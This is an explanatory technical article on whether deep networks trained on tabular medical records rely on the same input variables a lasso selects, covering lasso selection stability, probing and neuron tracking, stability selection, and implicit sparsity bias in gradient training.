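# Do deep networks trained on tabular medical records recover the features that a sparse linear model selects?

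## What does it mean for a network to recover the features of a sparse linear model?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. It usually contains demographic details, diagnoses, examinations, laboratory results, prescriptions, sensor readings and written notes, according to *Deep EHR*, a survey of neural networks applied to such files (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017). Researchers who want to predict an outcome from these files, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge, often flatten them into a table and fit a model to it. The lasso, a linear model with a penalty on its coefficients, gives them a short list of variables, each with a coefficient. A deep network takes in every column and computes its own unnamed intermediate quantities. Saying that the network "recovers" what the lasso selected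 can mean at least three things, and a network can satisfy one of these meanings while failing another.

### From a patient's file to a table

Each row of the invented table below is a patient. The first column identifies the patient, the last column is the outcome, and the columns in between are input variables.

| Patient | Age | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Potassium (mmol/L) | I509: heart failure | J9600: acute respiratory failure | Hospital visits, past year | Readmitted within 30 days |
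|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 47 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 68 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 74 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 59 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

I509 and J9600 are diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the International Classification of Diseases. Shickel and colleagues count about 68,000 such codes, so a table with one column per code is very wide and mostly zeros.

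Real tables can be much narrower. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used 46 input variables to predict death among 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. As is common in medical data, a zero in a laboratory column of this table often means that nobody ran the test or that someone assumed the result was normal. For the same reason, 91% of the patients have a heart rate of zero. Such a column reflects what the clinicians decided to measure as well as the patient's body, and both kinds of model can use that information.

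### The lasso and its selected set

For an outcome coded 0 or 1, the lasso is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, meaning a charge on the absolute size of each coefficient. Fitting it means solving

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\eta_i}\big)-y_i\,\eta_i\Big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|,\qquad \eta_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}.$$

$N$ is the number of patients and $p$ the number of input variables; $x_{ij}$ is the value of variable $j$ for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. Each variable has one coefficient $\beta_j$. The intercept $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk and is not penalized. The sum $\eta_i$ is the log-odds of readmission, and $1/(1+e^{-\eta_i})$ is the corresponding probability. The term in square brackets is the log loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to what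 happened. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ controls how strongly non-zero coefficients are penalized.

The penalty depends on the units of each variable. Recording creatinine in different units, for example, changes the size of its coefficient and therefore the penalty on it. Nadeem and Jabri (2023), in *Stable variable ranking and selection in regularized logistic regression*, note that variables are normally standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that the penalty is meaningful.

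The exact zeros come from the corner that $|\beta_j|$ has at zero, as *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a study of breast cancer risk prediction, points out. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, give the algorithm that makes this visible. In the simpler case of linear regression, it visits one variable at a time and computes $z_j$, the coefficient that variable would get if it alone had to explain what the other variables leave unexplained. It then replaces the coefficient by

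$$\beta_j \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a variable with $z_j = 0.08$ gets a coefficient of exactly zero, and one with $z_j = 0.30$ gets a coefficient of 0.20. For logistic regression, the algorithm replaces the log loss with a quadratic approximation around the current coefficients, solves that problem the same way, and repeats.

The selected set, written $S$ below, contains the variables with non-zero coefficients. Its size depends on $\lambda$, which analysts usually choose by cross-validation, scoring each candidate value on patients left out of the fit. The tutorial for glmnet, Friedman and colleagues' software for the method, demonstrates this on a practice dataset with 20 input variables. The value of $\lambda$ with the lowest error keeps 9 of them, and a larger value, whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, keeps 8.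 When several variables are nearly duplicates, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. Which one it keeps is somewhat arbitrary, so a different sample of patients can produce a different set.

### The network

The standard deep model for a table is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. A two-layer version has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and one output:

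$$h_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{j=1}^{p}W_{kj}\,x_j\Big)\quad (k=1,\dots,m),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(c+\sum_{k=1}^{m}v_k h_k\right)}}.$$

The weight $W_{kj}$ sets how strongly variable $j$ affects neuron $k$'s total, and $b_k$ shifts that total up or down. The neuron then applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the total. A common choice is the rectifier, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result $h_k$ is the neuron's activation for that patient. The output weights $v_k$ and the constant $c$ combine the activations into log-odds, which the last step converts into the predicted probability $\hat p$. Deeper networks repeat the first equation, using one layer's activations as the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the log loss, the same quantity as in the square bracket of the lasso.

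The lasso gives age a single coefficient $\beta_j$, but the network has no single number to compare with it. Age has $m$ weights in the network's first layer alone, and its influence on the prediction also depends on every $v_k$ and on which neurons are at zero for a given patient.

### Three meanings of "recover"

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Shickel and colleagues use it for an attribute extracted from the data as input to a model, while researchers who study the insides of networks use it for something the network computes. Clearer terms are "input variable" for a column of the table and "learned feature" for a quantity inside the network.

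The weakest useful claim is *reliance*, which means that the network's output depends on the variables in $S$. Changing variables in $S$, such as a patient's age and visit count, should move $\hat p$, and changing the variables that the lasso dropped should barely move it. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a network may use everything in $S$ and many other variables as well. Correlated columns complicate the test. If the lasso kept creatinine and the network relies on blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, the two models use different columns but much of the same information. Reliance also differs from sufficiency, which concerns how well a second network would predict if it received only the columns in $S$.

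A different claim is that the variables in $S$ are *decodable*, meaning that one can work out their values from the activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$ alone. The usual test is a probe, a simple model that predicts a variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the variable, but not that the network's output depends on that information.

The strictest claim about the network's internals is *tracking*, which means that for each variable in $S$, one neuron's activation rises and falls with that variable across patients, and with little else. Researchers test this by measuring the correlation between the neuron's activation and the variable.

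Decodability and tracking are two ends of one scale. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trains logistic probes on language models and limits each probe to $k$ neurons. Such a probe tests decodability when $k$ covers the whole layer, and comes close to testing tracking when $k=1$. One way the study chooses the neurons is by putting an L1 penalty on the probe, which amounts to running the lasso again with neurons in place of input variables. According to *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), an L1 penalty isolates a few focused neurons, while an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights, keeps groups of correlated neurons together. A single neuron selected by an L1 probe may therefore have several near-copies.

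There is reason to doubt that we should expect tracking at all. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where the same group publishes, describes the alternative hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, meaning weighted combinations of many neurons.

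### A network that relies on two variables and tracks neither

A network of four neurons is enough to pull the three claims apart. Suppose that a lasso keeps two variables, standardised age $x_1$ with coefficient 0.9 and standardised visit count $x_2$ with coefficient 0.5, and sets the rest to zero. Leaving the intercept aside, its log-odds are $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$. Now take an MLP with these neurons:

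$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_4=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

and log-odds of $0.7h_1-0.7h_2+0.2h_3-0.2h_4$. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the first pair of neurons contributes $0.7(x_1+x_2)$ and the other pair $0.2(x_1-x_2)$. The total is $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$, exactly the lasso's answer for every possible patient. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in age and two above it in visits has activations 3, 0, 0 and 1, which give log-odds of $2.1-0.2=1.9$; the lasso gives $0.9+1.0=1.9$.

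Reliance therefore holds perfectly, and so does decodability, because $(h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4)/2$ equals age and $(h_1-h_2-h_3+h_4)/2$ equals the visit count. But tracking fails. If age and visits are independent and normally distributed, each of the four neurons has a correlation of about 0.61 in absolute value with both variables. An investigator who checked only age might well label $h_1$ an age neuron. These correlations weaken as each neuron mixes more variables. If each neuron combines sixteen selected variables in equal proportions, its correlation with any one of them drops to about 0.21, yet 32 such neurons can still encode all sixteen exactly. In this arrangement, called distributed coding, the layer as a whole encodes variables that no single neuron tracks.

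Two small changes to the example show that the other links do not always hold. If the network has only two neurons, $\max(0,u)$ and $\max(0,-u)$ with $u=0.9x_1+0.5x_2$, and outputs their difference, its predictions are the same as before. But the hidden layer now holds only the risk score $u$, and the best possible probe explains about 76% of the variance in age and 24% of the variance in visits. The network therefore relies on both variables even though neither can be fully decoded from its hidden layer. If the original network instead gains a fifth neuron that copies potassium and has an output weight of zero, that neuron tracks potassium perfectly, but potassium has no effect on the prediction. A high correlation between a neuron and a variable therefore does not prove that the network uses the variable.

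These constructions show what is possible. Which arrangement training actually produces is an empirical matter.

### Why it matters whether they match

The practical reason for asking is to audit the network. If the two models use the same information, a person can read the simple one to learn what the opaque one is doing. Caruana and colleagues describe a case from the mid-1990s in which patients' safety depended on this inference. A project was training models to predict death from pneumonia so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance.) But a less accurate, readable system of rules had learned that a history of asthma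 lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have endangered them.

The team concluded that if the rules linked asthma to lower risk, the networks had certainly learned that link too. They knew ways to repair that fault in the networks, but they could not tell what else needed repair, so they used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient.

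The conclusion about what the networks relied on was a plausible inference, but the account includes no test of the networks themselves. It was also a poor guide to what else they might have learned. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that in a newer readable model fitted to the same data, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. He believes the old network had learned these patterns too, and that the team missed them because the rule system had no rules about them. A readable model can alert an auditor to the patterns it contains, but the absence of a pattern is much weaker evidence about what a network has learned.

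Tracking would also give the auditor a place to intervene. If a neuron were devoted to asthma, the auditor might be able to correct the network by changing that neuron's output weight, much as the team could correct the regression. In the four-neuron network above, however, setting the output weight of $h_1$ to zero changes the effects of both age and visits.

The comparison also bears on the broader claim that different learners arrive at the same features, which researchers call universality or convergent learning. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as the tendency of networks with different starting weights to develop functionally similar features. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that a wide variety of learning systems will settle on roughly the summaries of the world that people use. The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis,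 as formulated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to, whereas *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the work of Gröger and colleagues to suggest that part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. Most of this research compares networks with other networks, on images and text. A lasso and an MLP are less alike than two networks are, but they could still match without converging in any deeper sense, because both train on the same columns to predict the same outcome. Where a few columns carry most of the signal, any competent learner will rely on them.

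## How stable is the set of variables that L1-regularised regression selects?

The set $S$ of variables that a lasso selects can change noticeably with a second sample of patients from the same hospital, yet anyone who checks a network against a lasso treats $S$ as a fixed reference. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) defines the stability of a selection method as the consistency of its choices across training sets from the same distribution. If stability is low, the features a network uses may differ from $S$ simply because of the sample used to fit the lasso.

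### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Take linear regression on standardised input variables that have no correlation with one another. Each coefficient is then a separate problem. If $z$ is the estimate without a penalty, the lasso minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta-z)^2+\lambda|\beta|.$$

Moving $\beta$ from zero towards $z$ lowers the first term, at first by $|z|$ per unit of movement, and raises the second by $\lambda$ per unit. When $|z|$ is below $\lambda$, any move increases the sum of the two terms, so the best value is exactly zero. When $|z|$ is above $\lambda$, the sum falls until $\beta$ is a distance $\lambda$ short of $z$, where the first term is falling by only $\lambda$ per unit. With $\lambda=0.10$, estimates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 become 0.40, 0.10 and 0. This is the glmnet update from the previous section, known as soft-thresholding. When the variables are uncorrelated,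 a single pass is enough.

A squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\beta^2$, is almost flat near zero, so no variable drops out. It shrinks the same three estimates to about 0.45, 0.18 and 0.045.

When the columns do correlate, a similar rule holds for the whole solution. Zhao and Yu (2006) state in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* that, apart from scaling constants, the absolute covariance between a variable and the model's residuals is exactly $\lambda$ if the variable's coefficient is non-zero and at most $\lambda$ if it is zero.

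The threshold makes selection unstable even when the variables are uncorrelated. With 1,000 patients and an outcome whose unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of $z$ is about 0.03. If the threshold is 0.10, a variable with a true effect of 0.20 is selected in practically every sample, one with a true effect of 0.12 in about three samples out of four, and one with a true effect of 0.05 in about one out of twenty. Variables that are selected in only some samples are common in medicine. *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification* (2014) notes that the variables in hospital records are often only weakly predictive, so the probability of selecting them is usually below 1. If twenty variables each had a three-in-four chance of being selected, independently of one another, all twenty would be selected in fewer than one sample in 200.

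### Columns that duplicate one another

Hospital tables contain many columns that measure nearly the same thing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of risk factors for infection after mitral valve surgery*, collected 91 variables on 1,223 patients. These included haemoglobin and haematocrit, which both reflect the quantity of red blood cells, as well as prothrombin time and its standardised version, INR.

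The extreme case is two identical columns. The prediction then depends only on the sum of their coefficients. Suppose the best sum is 0.40.

| Coefficients of the two columns | Sum | L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Squared penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
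| 0.60 and −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Every split in which both coefficients have the same sign (or one is zero) has the same fit and the same L1 penalty, so the lasso's objective doesn't favour any of them, and the software determines which one the analyst gets. If the unpenalised estimate is 0.50 and $\lambda$ is 0.10, an algorithm that visits one column at a time gives 0.40 to the first column it reaches. The remaining 0.10 equals the threshold, so the second coefficient stays at zero. Swapping the two columns would reverse the result.

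When two variables are near-duplicates, chance differences between samples determine which one the lasso selects, as column order does for exact duplicates. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this for two equally good proxies for one unmeasured quantity. The lasso tends to select either proxy with equal probability, and the next variable to enter the model is not the other proxy. Real pairs are usually less evenly matched. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for early outcomes*, a study of surgery for lymphoedema, refitted the lasso on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, each the size of the original sample and drawn from its patients at random with replacement. Severity grade and preoperative excess volume had a correlation of 0.67. The lasso kept severity grade in 83.4% of resamples and excess volume in 61.3%.

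### When more patients do not help

One might hope that a large enough hospital database would settle the matter. Zhao and Yu showed that it need not, even if the outcome really does follow a sparse linear model. Let $R$ be the matrix of correlations among the variables that truly matter, and let $s$ list the signs of their effects as $+1$ or $-1$. For an irrelevant variable $k$, let $r_k$ list its correlations with the variables that matter. The irrepresentable condition requires, for every irrelevant variable,

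$$\left|\,r_k^{\top}R^{-1}s\,\right|<1.$$

The vector $R^{-1}r_k$ holds the coefficients from a regression of variable $k$ on the relevant variables, so the condition limits how far the relevant variables can represent an irrelevant one. If the condition holds with some margin, then with a suitable $\lambda$ the probability of selecting exactly the right variables, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the sample grows. If an irrelevant variable exceeds the limit, no choice of $\lambda$ makes that probability approach 1.

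Suppose heart failure and chronic kidney disease are independent and each raises a standardised risk score by 1. A diuretic prescription has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each disease. Then $R$ is the identity matrix and the left-hand side is $0.6+0.6=1.2$, which is over the limit.

If the model leaves out the diuretic, the penalty shrinks each true coefficient from 1 to $1-\lambda$, and $\lambda x_1+\lambda x_2$ remains unexplained. The diuretic's covariance with that remainder is $1.2\lambda$, but a variable's coefficient can stay at zero only if this covariance is at most $\lambda$, so the diuretic must enter the model. With $\lambda=0.10$, the coefficients are 0.86 for each true variable and 0.07 for the diuretic, even with infinitely many patients. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the false coefficient without removing it, and in a finite sample it also lets in noise.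 Zhao and Yu describe the irrelevant variable as compensating for the excessive shrinkage of the relevant ones.

Whether the condition holds also depends on the signs of the effects. If kidney disease lowered the risk instead, the sum would be $0.6-0.6=0$ and the condition would hold. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar pair of cases with 1,000 observations and an irrelevant variable that had a correlation of two thirds with each true predictor. The lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it when the true effects were 2 and 3, but a suitable penalty excluded it when they were −2 and 3.

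It is harder to say how often the condition fails on real tables. On random correlation matrices, Zhao and Yu found that it held in 83.1% of cases with 32 variables of which 4 mattered, in 22.3% when 8 of the 32 mattered, and in none of 1,000 cases with 256 variables of which 64 mattered. These rates may not apply to hospital tables, whose correlations are not random, and nobody can verify that readmission follows a sparse linear model in the first place. The result still affects how to interpret a mismatch, because a network that ignored the diuretic would disagree with $S$ as a result of the lasso's error.

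### The strength of the penalty

The number of variables selected depends on the penalty $\lambda$, ranging from nearly all of them at $\lambda=0$ to none when $\lambda$ is large enough. Cross-validation picks a value that predicts well, which tends to be too small for identifying the relevant variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, demonstrated this with measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes had no real relation to the outcome. The cross-validated lasso still selected 14 of them.

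The number of selected variables can also vary widely from one resample to the next. In *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic spondylitis*, the lasso started from 50 clinical variables and kept between 13 and all 50 of them across 1,000 bootstrap resamples, with a mean of 25. The researchers used the penalty with the lowest cross-validated error.

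Holding the penalty fixed removes one cause of variation. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* used a fixed penalty, also with 50 candidates, and 15 of them were selected in at least 80% of resamples, led by heart rate at 99.5%. Symptom duration was selected in 52.2%. C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker of inflammation, was selected in only 34.0%, while neutrophil percentage, which also rises with inflammation, reached 96.0%. This difference doesn't show that C-reactive protein carries little information about appendicitis, because, according to the study, several predictors were correlated and the frequencies describe reproducibility, not importance.

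### The elastic net and stability selection

The elastic net adds a squared term to the lasso's penalty:

$$\lambda\Big(a\sum_j|\beta_j|+(1-a)\sum_j\beta_j^2\Big),\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

With $a=1$ this is the lasso. For any smaller $a$, the squared term favours splitting the weight equally between identical columns, so both stay in the model and the list of selected variables is longer. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* compared the options on breast cancer data. Ridge regression, which uses only the squared penalty, kept every variable in every resample. The lasso was more sensitive to resampling, while the elastic net selected groups of correlated variables together at consistently high frequencies. All of them separated the test cases almost perfectly, so predictive accuracy did not reflect these differences in selection.

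Stability selection keeps the lasso and changes how the analyst uses it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's procedure takes a random half of the patients, fits the lasso over a range of penalties, records which variables it selects, and repeats this with new random halves; they consider 100 repetitions sufficient. The final list contains each variable whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff $\pi$ at some penalty in the range. Cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9 gave very similar results in their experience. If each run selects $q$ variables on average out of $p$, the expected number $E(V)$ of irrelevant variables on the final list satisfies

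$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

For a hospital table with 3,338 columns and a cutoff of 0.9, letting each run select 51 variables keeps the expected number of irrelevant variables selected below 1. The bound assumes that the lasso selects all irrelevant variables equally often, which is doubtful when some are near-copies of relevant variables and others are unrelated to anything. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that this assumption is not guaranteed to hold for real data, but they found that the bound held up well in their examples.

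Resampling alone does not remove the diuretic, because the lasso selects it in nearly every half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated the same arrangement with 200 variables and 200 observations, and found that the ordinary lasso always selected the irrelevant variable once its correlation with each true predictor exceeded 0.5. Their remedy, the randomised lasso, also varies the penalty on each variable at random from run to run. Suppose each of the three penalties is either $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$ with equal probability. In a very large sample with a small $\lambda$, the randomised lasso selects both diseases every time but the diuretic in only five of the eight possible penalty combinations, so a selection-frequency cutoff of 0.9 would exclude the diuretic but a cutoff of 0.6 would not.

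Near-duplicates cause a different problem, which *Cluster Stability Selection* calls vote-splitting. If haemoglobin and haematocrit predict the outcome equally well and the lasso picks one of them in each run, each is selected in about 50% of runs. A weaker variable with no near-duplicate can reach 100%. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) restates the theorem that gives these limits. With a cutoff of 60%, the final list would contain the weaker variable and neither measure of red blood cells, although every run had selected one of them. The natural fix, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention, is to record how often the lasso selects at least one variable from a related set.

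### Measured stability on hospital records

There are several ways to score agreement between selected sets. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) uses the share of resamples that reproduce the original list exactly, the length of each list, and the Jaccard index, which is the number of variables on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The Jaccard index has a weakness when lists are long relative to the table. Two random lists of 30 variables from a 46-column table, the width of the pneumonia data above, share about 20 by chance, which already gives a Jaccard index of about 0.48. The consistency index corrects for this. For two lists of length $k$ from $d$ variables, with $r$ in common, it is

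$$\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

which is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones.

In *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records*, Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2014) used both indices on data from 1,088 heart failure patients at an Australian hospital. They fitted a Cox model with an L1 penalty on 3,338 variables to predict the time until readmission. Many of these variables overlap. Among the top predictors, emergency admissions in the past three months and emergency admissions one to two years ago are separate columns, as are chronic kidney disease and disorders of the kidney and ureter. The researchers added a penalty that makes the coefficients of related columns more similar, such as those for two diagnosis codes with the same prefix or the same event in two time windows. This raised both indices at every list length they tried and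 did not reduce the AUC, which was 0.64.

In *Stabilizing Linear Prediction Models using Autoencoder* (2016), the same team, Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues, measured how uncertain individual coefficients are. They predicted readmission within six months from the heart failure table and refitted each model on 500 bootstrap resamples. The lasso kept 550 variables and the elastic net 753. For each of the top 50 variables, they divided the mean coefficient across resamples by its standard deviation. By the usual 95% standard, only 3 of the 50 lasso coefficients were distinguishable from zero, against 21 for the elastic net. All 50 were distinguishable in versions that tied the coefficients to patterns of correlation in the data, which a small network learned jointly with the prediction model. These gains in stability did not improve prediction. A penalty that pulls coefficients towards a common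 structure makes them more repeatable whether or not the structure is right, so the result for these versions is weaker evidence of a correct list than it appears. The lasso result is more informative, because it suggests that the coefficients in a single lasso fit on such a table would be mostly sampling noise, even for the top variables.

More recently, *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) measured stability in predicting opioid use disorder. Across bootstrap resamples, the elastic net's lists of its top 100 codes had an average Jaccard index of 0.689, so two lists shared roughly 82 codes. With 300 codes the index was 0.684. The three other methods in the study scored from 0.77 to 0.98, and the study attributes the elastic net's lower score to correlated diagnoses. A pure lasso would probably be no more stable than the elastic net, since it lacks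 the term that keeps correlated codes together. A high index does not show that the selection is accurate, because a method that returned the same 100 codes for any data would score 1.

These indices also depend on the resampling method. Bootstrap samples of the same patients overlap, and *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found in a simulation that how often bootstrapped lassos select a variable is a biased estimate of how often lassos fitted to fresh data select it. Smaller subsamples left the bias largely unchanged. If there are enough patients, fitting the lasso separately to two non-overlapping halves is a cleaner check, although each fit then has less data.

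### The same problem with neurons as columns

The same difficulty arose in a study of a language model. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined a claim that a handful of neurons signal when a model is about to give a false answer. The study fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to tell consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. The table had 348,160 columns, far more than any hospital table discussed here, and each column held a score for a neuron's contribution in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

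Across three sets of questions, the regression selected 22 neurons, 19 of which had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had left out. Cavus and colleagues then refitted the regression on five bootstrap resamples per question set and found average Jaccard indices of 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. Five resamples are few, and with lists of four to ten neurons, a single substitution changes the index considerably. But the selection also changed when they ranked the neurons using a squared penalty instead and took the same number from the top. The two lists overlapped by 10%, 25% and 0%.

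In one of their results, the neurons selected on general web questions did not overlap at all with those selected on biomedical questions. Yet the regression fitted to the web questions, applied unchanged to the biomedical ones, reached an AUC of 0.81, so the two sets contained much of the same information despite the mismatch.

### What to compare a network with

Matching a network to one lasso fit column by column is therefore a poor test. Suppose one model relies on haemoglobin, INR and creatinine, and the other on haematocrit, prothrombin time and creatinine. Their Jaccard index is only 0.2, because they share one column out of five. Grouping the columns by what they measure would make the two models agree completely. The groups can come from correlations, shared code prefixes or clinical knowledge, but the analyst should fix them before looking at the network and keep them narrow, because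 very broad groups would make almost any two models agree.

The comparison also needs a measure of how closely lassos fitted to different samples of patients agree with each other. If two such lassos have a Jaccard index of 0.69, a network that scores 0.65 against one of them is about as close to it as another lasso would be, while a network that scores 0.20 is using largely different variables. The agreement between lassos is a practical ceiling on the network's score but not a mathematical one, because a network's list could in principle fall in the middle of the lassos' lists and match each of them better than they match each other. Training a network also involves chance, so it makes sense to resample both models and report network-to-network agreement alongside the lasso-to-lasso and network-to-lasso figures.

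An overlap is hard to interpret without such baselines. In the heart surgery data, Zhang and colleagues selected 35 variables with the lasso and 47 with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and kept the 21 that both had chosen. Two random lists of those lengths from 91 columns would share about 18, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Disagreements between lasso and network rankings need the same check before anyone interprets them as differences in what the models learned.

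## Does gradient training push a network towards few input variables?

The lasso selects few variables because of its penalty. An MLP has no penalty on the number of columns it uses unless its design adds one, so in ordinary training any preference for few variables must come from the starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes from them. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. Theoretical results conflict on whether it exists, but much of the conflict disappears once we specify whether "few" means few columns of the table or few weighted combinations of columns.

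### A nearly linear function comes first

A network can represent very complicated functions, but early in training it tends to behave like a linear model. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured this with mutual information. Write $I(F;Y)$ for how much the network's predictions $F$ reduce uncertainty about the outcome $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ for how much they still reduce it once the predictions $L$ of a linear classifier are known. The difference,

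$$\mu = I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L),$$

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

On three image tasks and one synthetic table with 100 columns, the linear part accounted for almost all of the early improvement. One image task was to separate two groups of categories that no linear classifier separates well. When the network first matched the best linear classifier's accuracy on this task, the linear part made up 80% of the network's information about the outcome, against 31% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The 80% is somewhat inflated because, for this task, the researchers chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network's own predictions. Later training added non-linear structure and kept the linear part, even when the network eventually fitted every training example.

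If the same holds for hospital tables, which the study did not include, a network that stops training early should be close to some linear model, but that model need not be sparse. When a linear model starts with all coefficients at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to that variable's covariance with the outcome. In the earlier example of two diseases and an irrelevant diuretic, the covariance is 1 for each disease and 1.2 for the diuretic, so the diuretic has the largest coefficient after one step. Any other column that is even slightly correlated with the outcome also gets a non-zero coefficient. The lasso's threshold would set these small coefficients to zero.

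### An L1-like bias in a simplified network

The best theoretical case for agreement with the lasso comes from a much simpler model than an MLP. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden unit receives only one column. Their main version computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_j,\qquad \beta_j=a_j^2-b_j^2,$$

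with every $a_j$ and $b_j$ starting at the same value $\alpha$. This is ordinary linear regression with an unusual way of writing the coefficients, but the notation changes how training proceeds. Since $a_j$ enters as a square, its gradient contains $a_j$ itself, and the weight changes at a rate proportional to its current size. A tiny weight barely moves at first and then grows exponentially. The variable with the fastest growth can account for the outcome before the others have moved noticeably from zero, and once nothing remains to explain, growth stops.

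An example with one training patient illustrates the result. The patient's two variables are 2 and 1 and the outcome is 2, so any coefficients with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$ fit exactly. The formula that Woodworth and colleagues derived gives $\beta_1=2\alpha^2\sinh(2c)$ and $\beta_2=2\alpha^2\sinh(c)$, where $c$ is chosen so that the model fits.

| Starting weight $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Sum of absolute values |
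|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and the last is the one with the smallest L1 norm, which a lasso approaches as its penalty goes to zero. Woodworth and colleagues proved that these are the two limits in general. At any actual starting value, the second coefficient is small but not zero, so even this network needs a cutoff to determine which variables count as selected.

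The two solutions need very different amounts of data. When a linear outcome depends on $r$ of $p$ independent normal variables, the minimum-L1 solution can predict well with on the order of $r\log p$ samples, whereas the minimum-squares solution needs on the order of $p$.

This result may not carry over well to a real MLP. The theorem assumes squared loss, infinitesimally small training steps and an exact fit to every training outcome. Caruana's pneumonia table has far more patients than columns, so it almost certainly has no exact linear fit. If none of its columns is redundant, there is a single best linear regression, which training eventually reaches from any starting weights. The bias can affect which solution training reaches only when there are several, as in the heart failure table from the previous section, where columns outnumber patients three to one.

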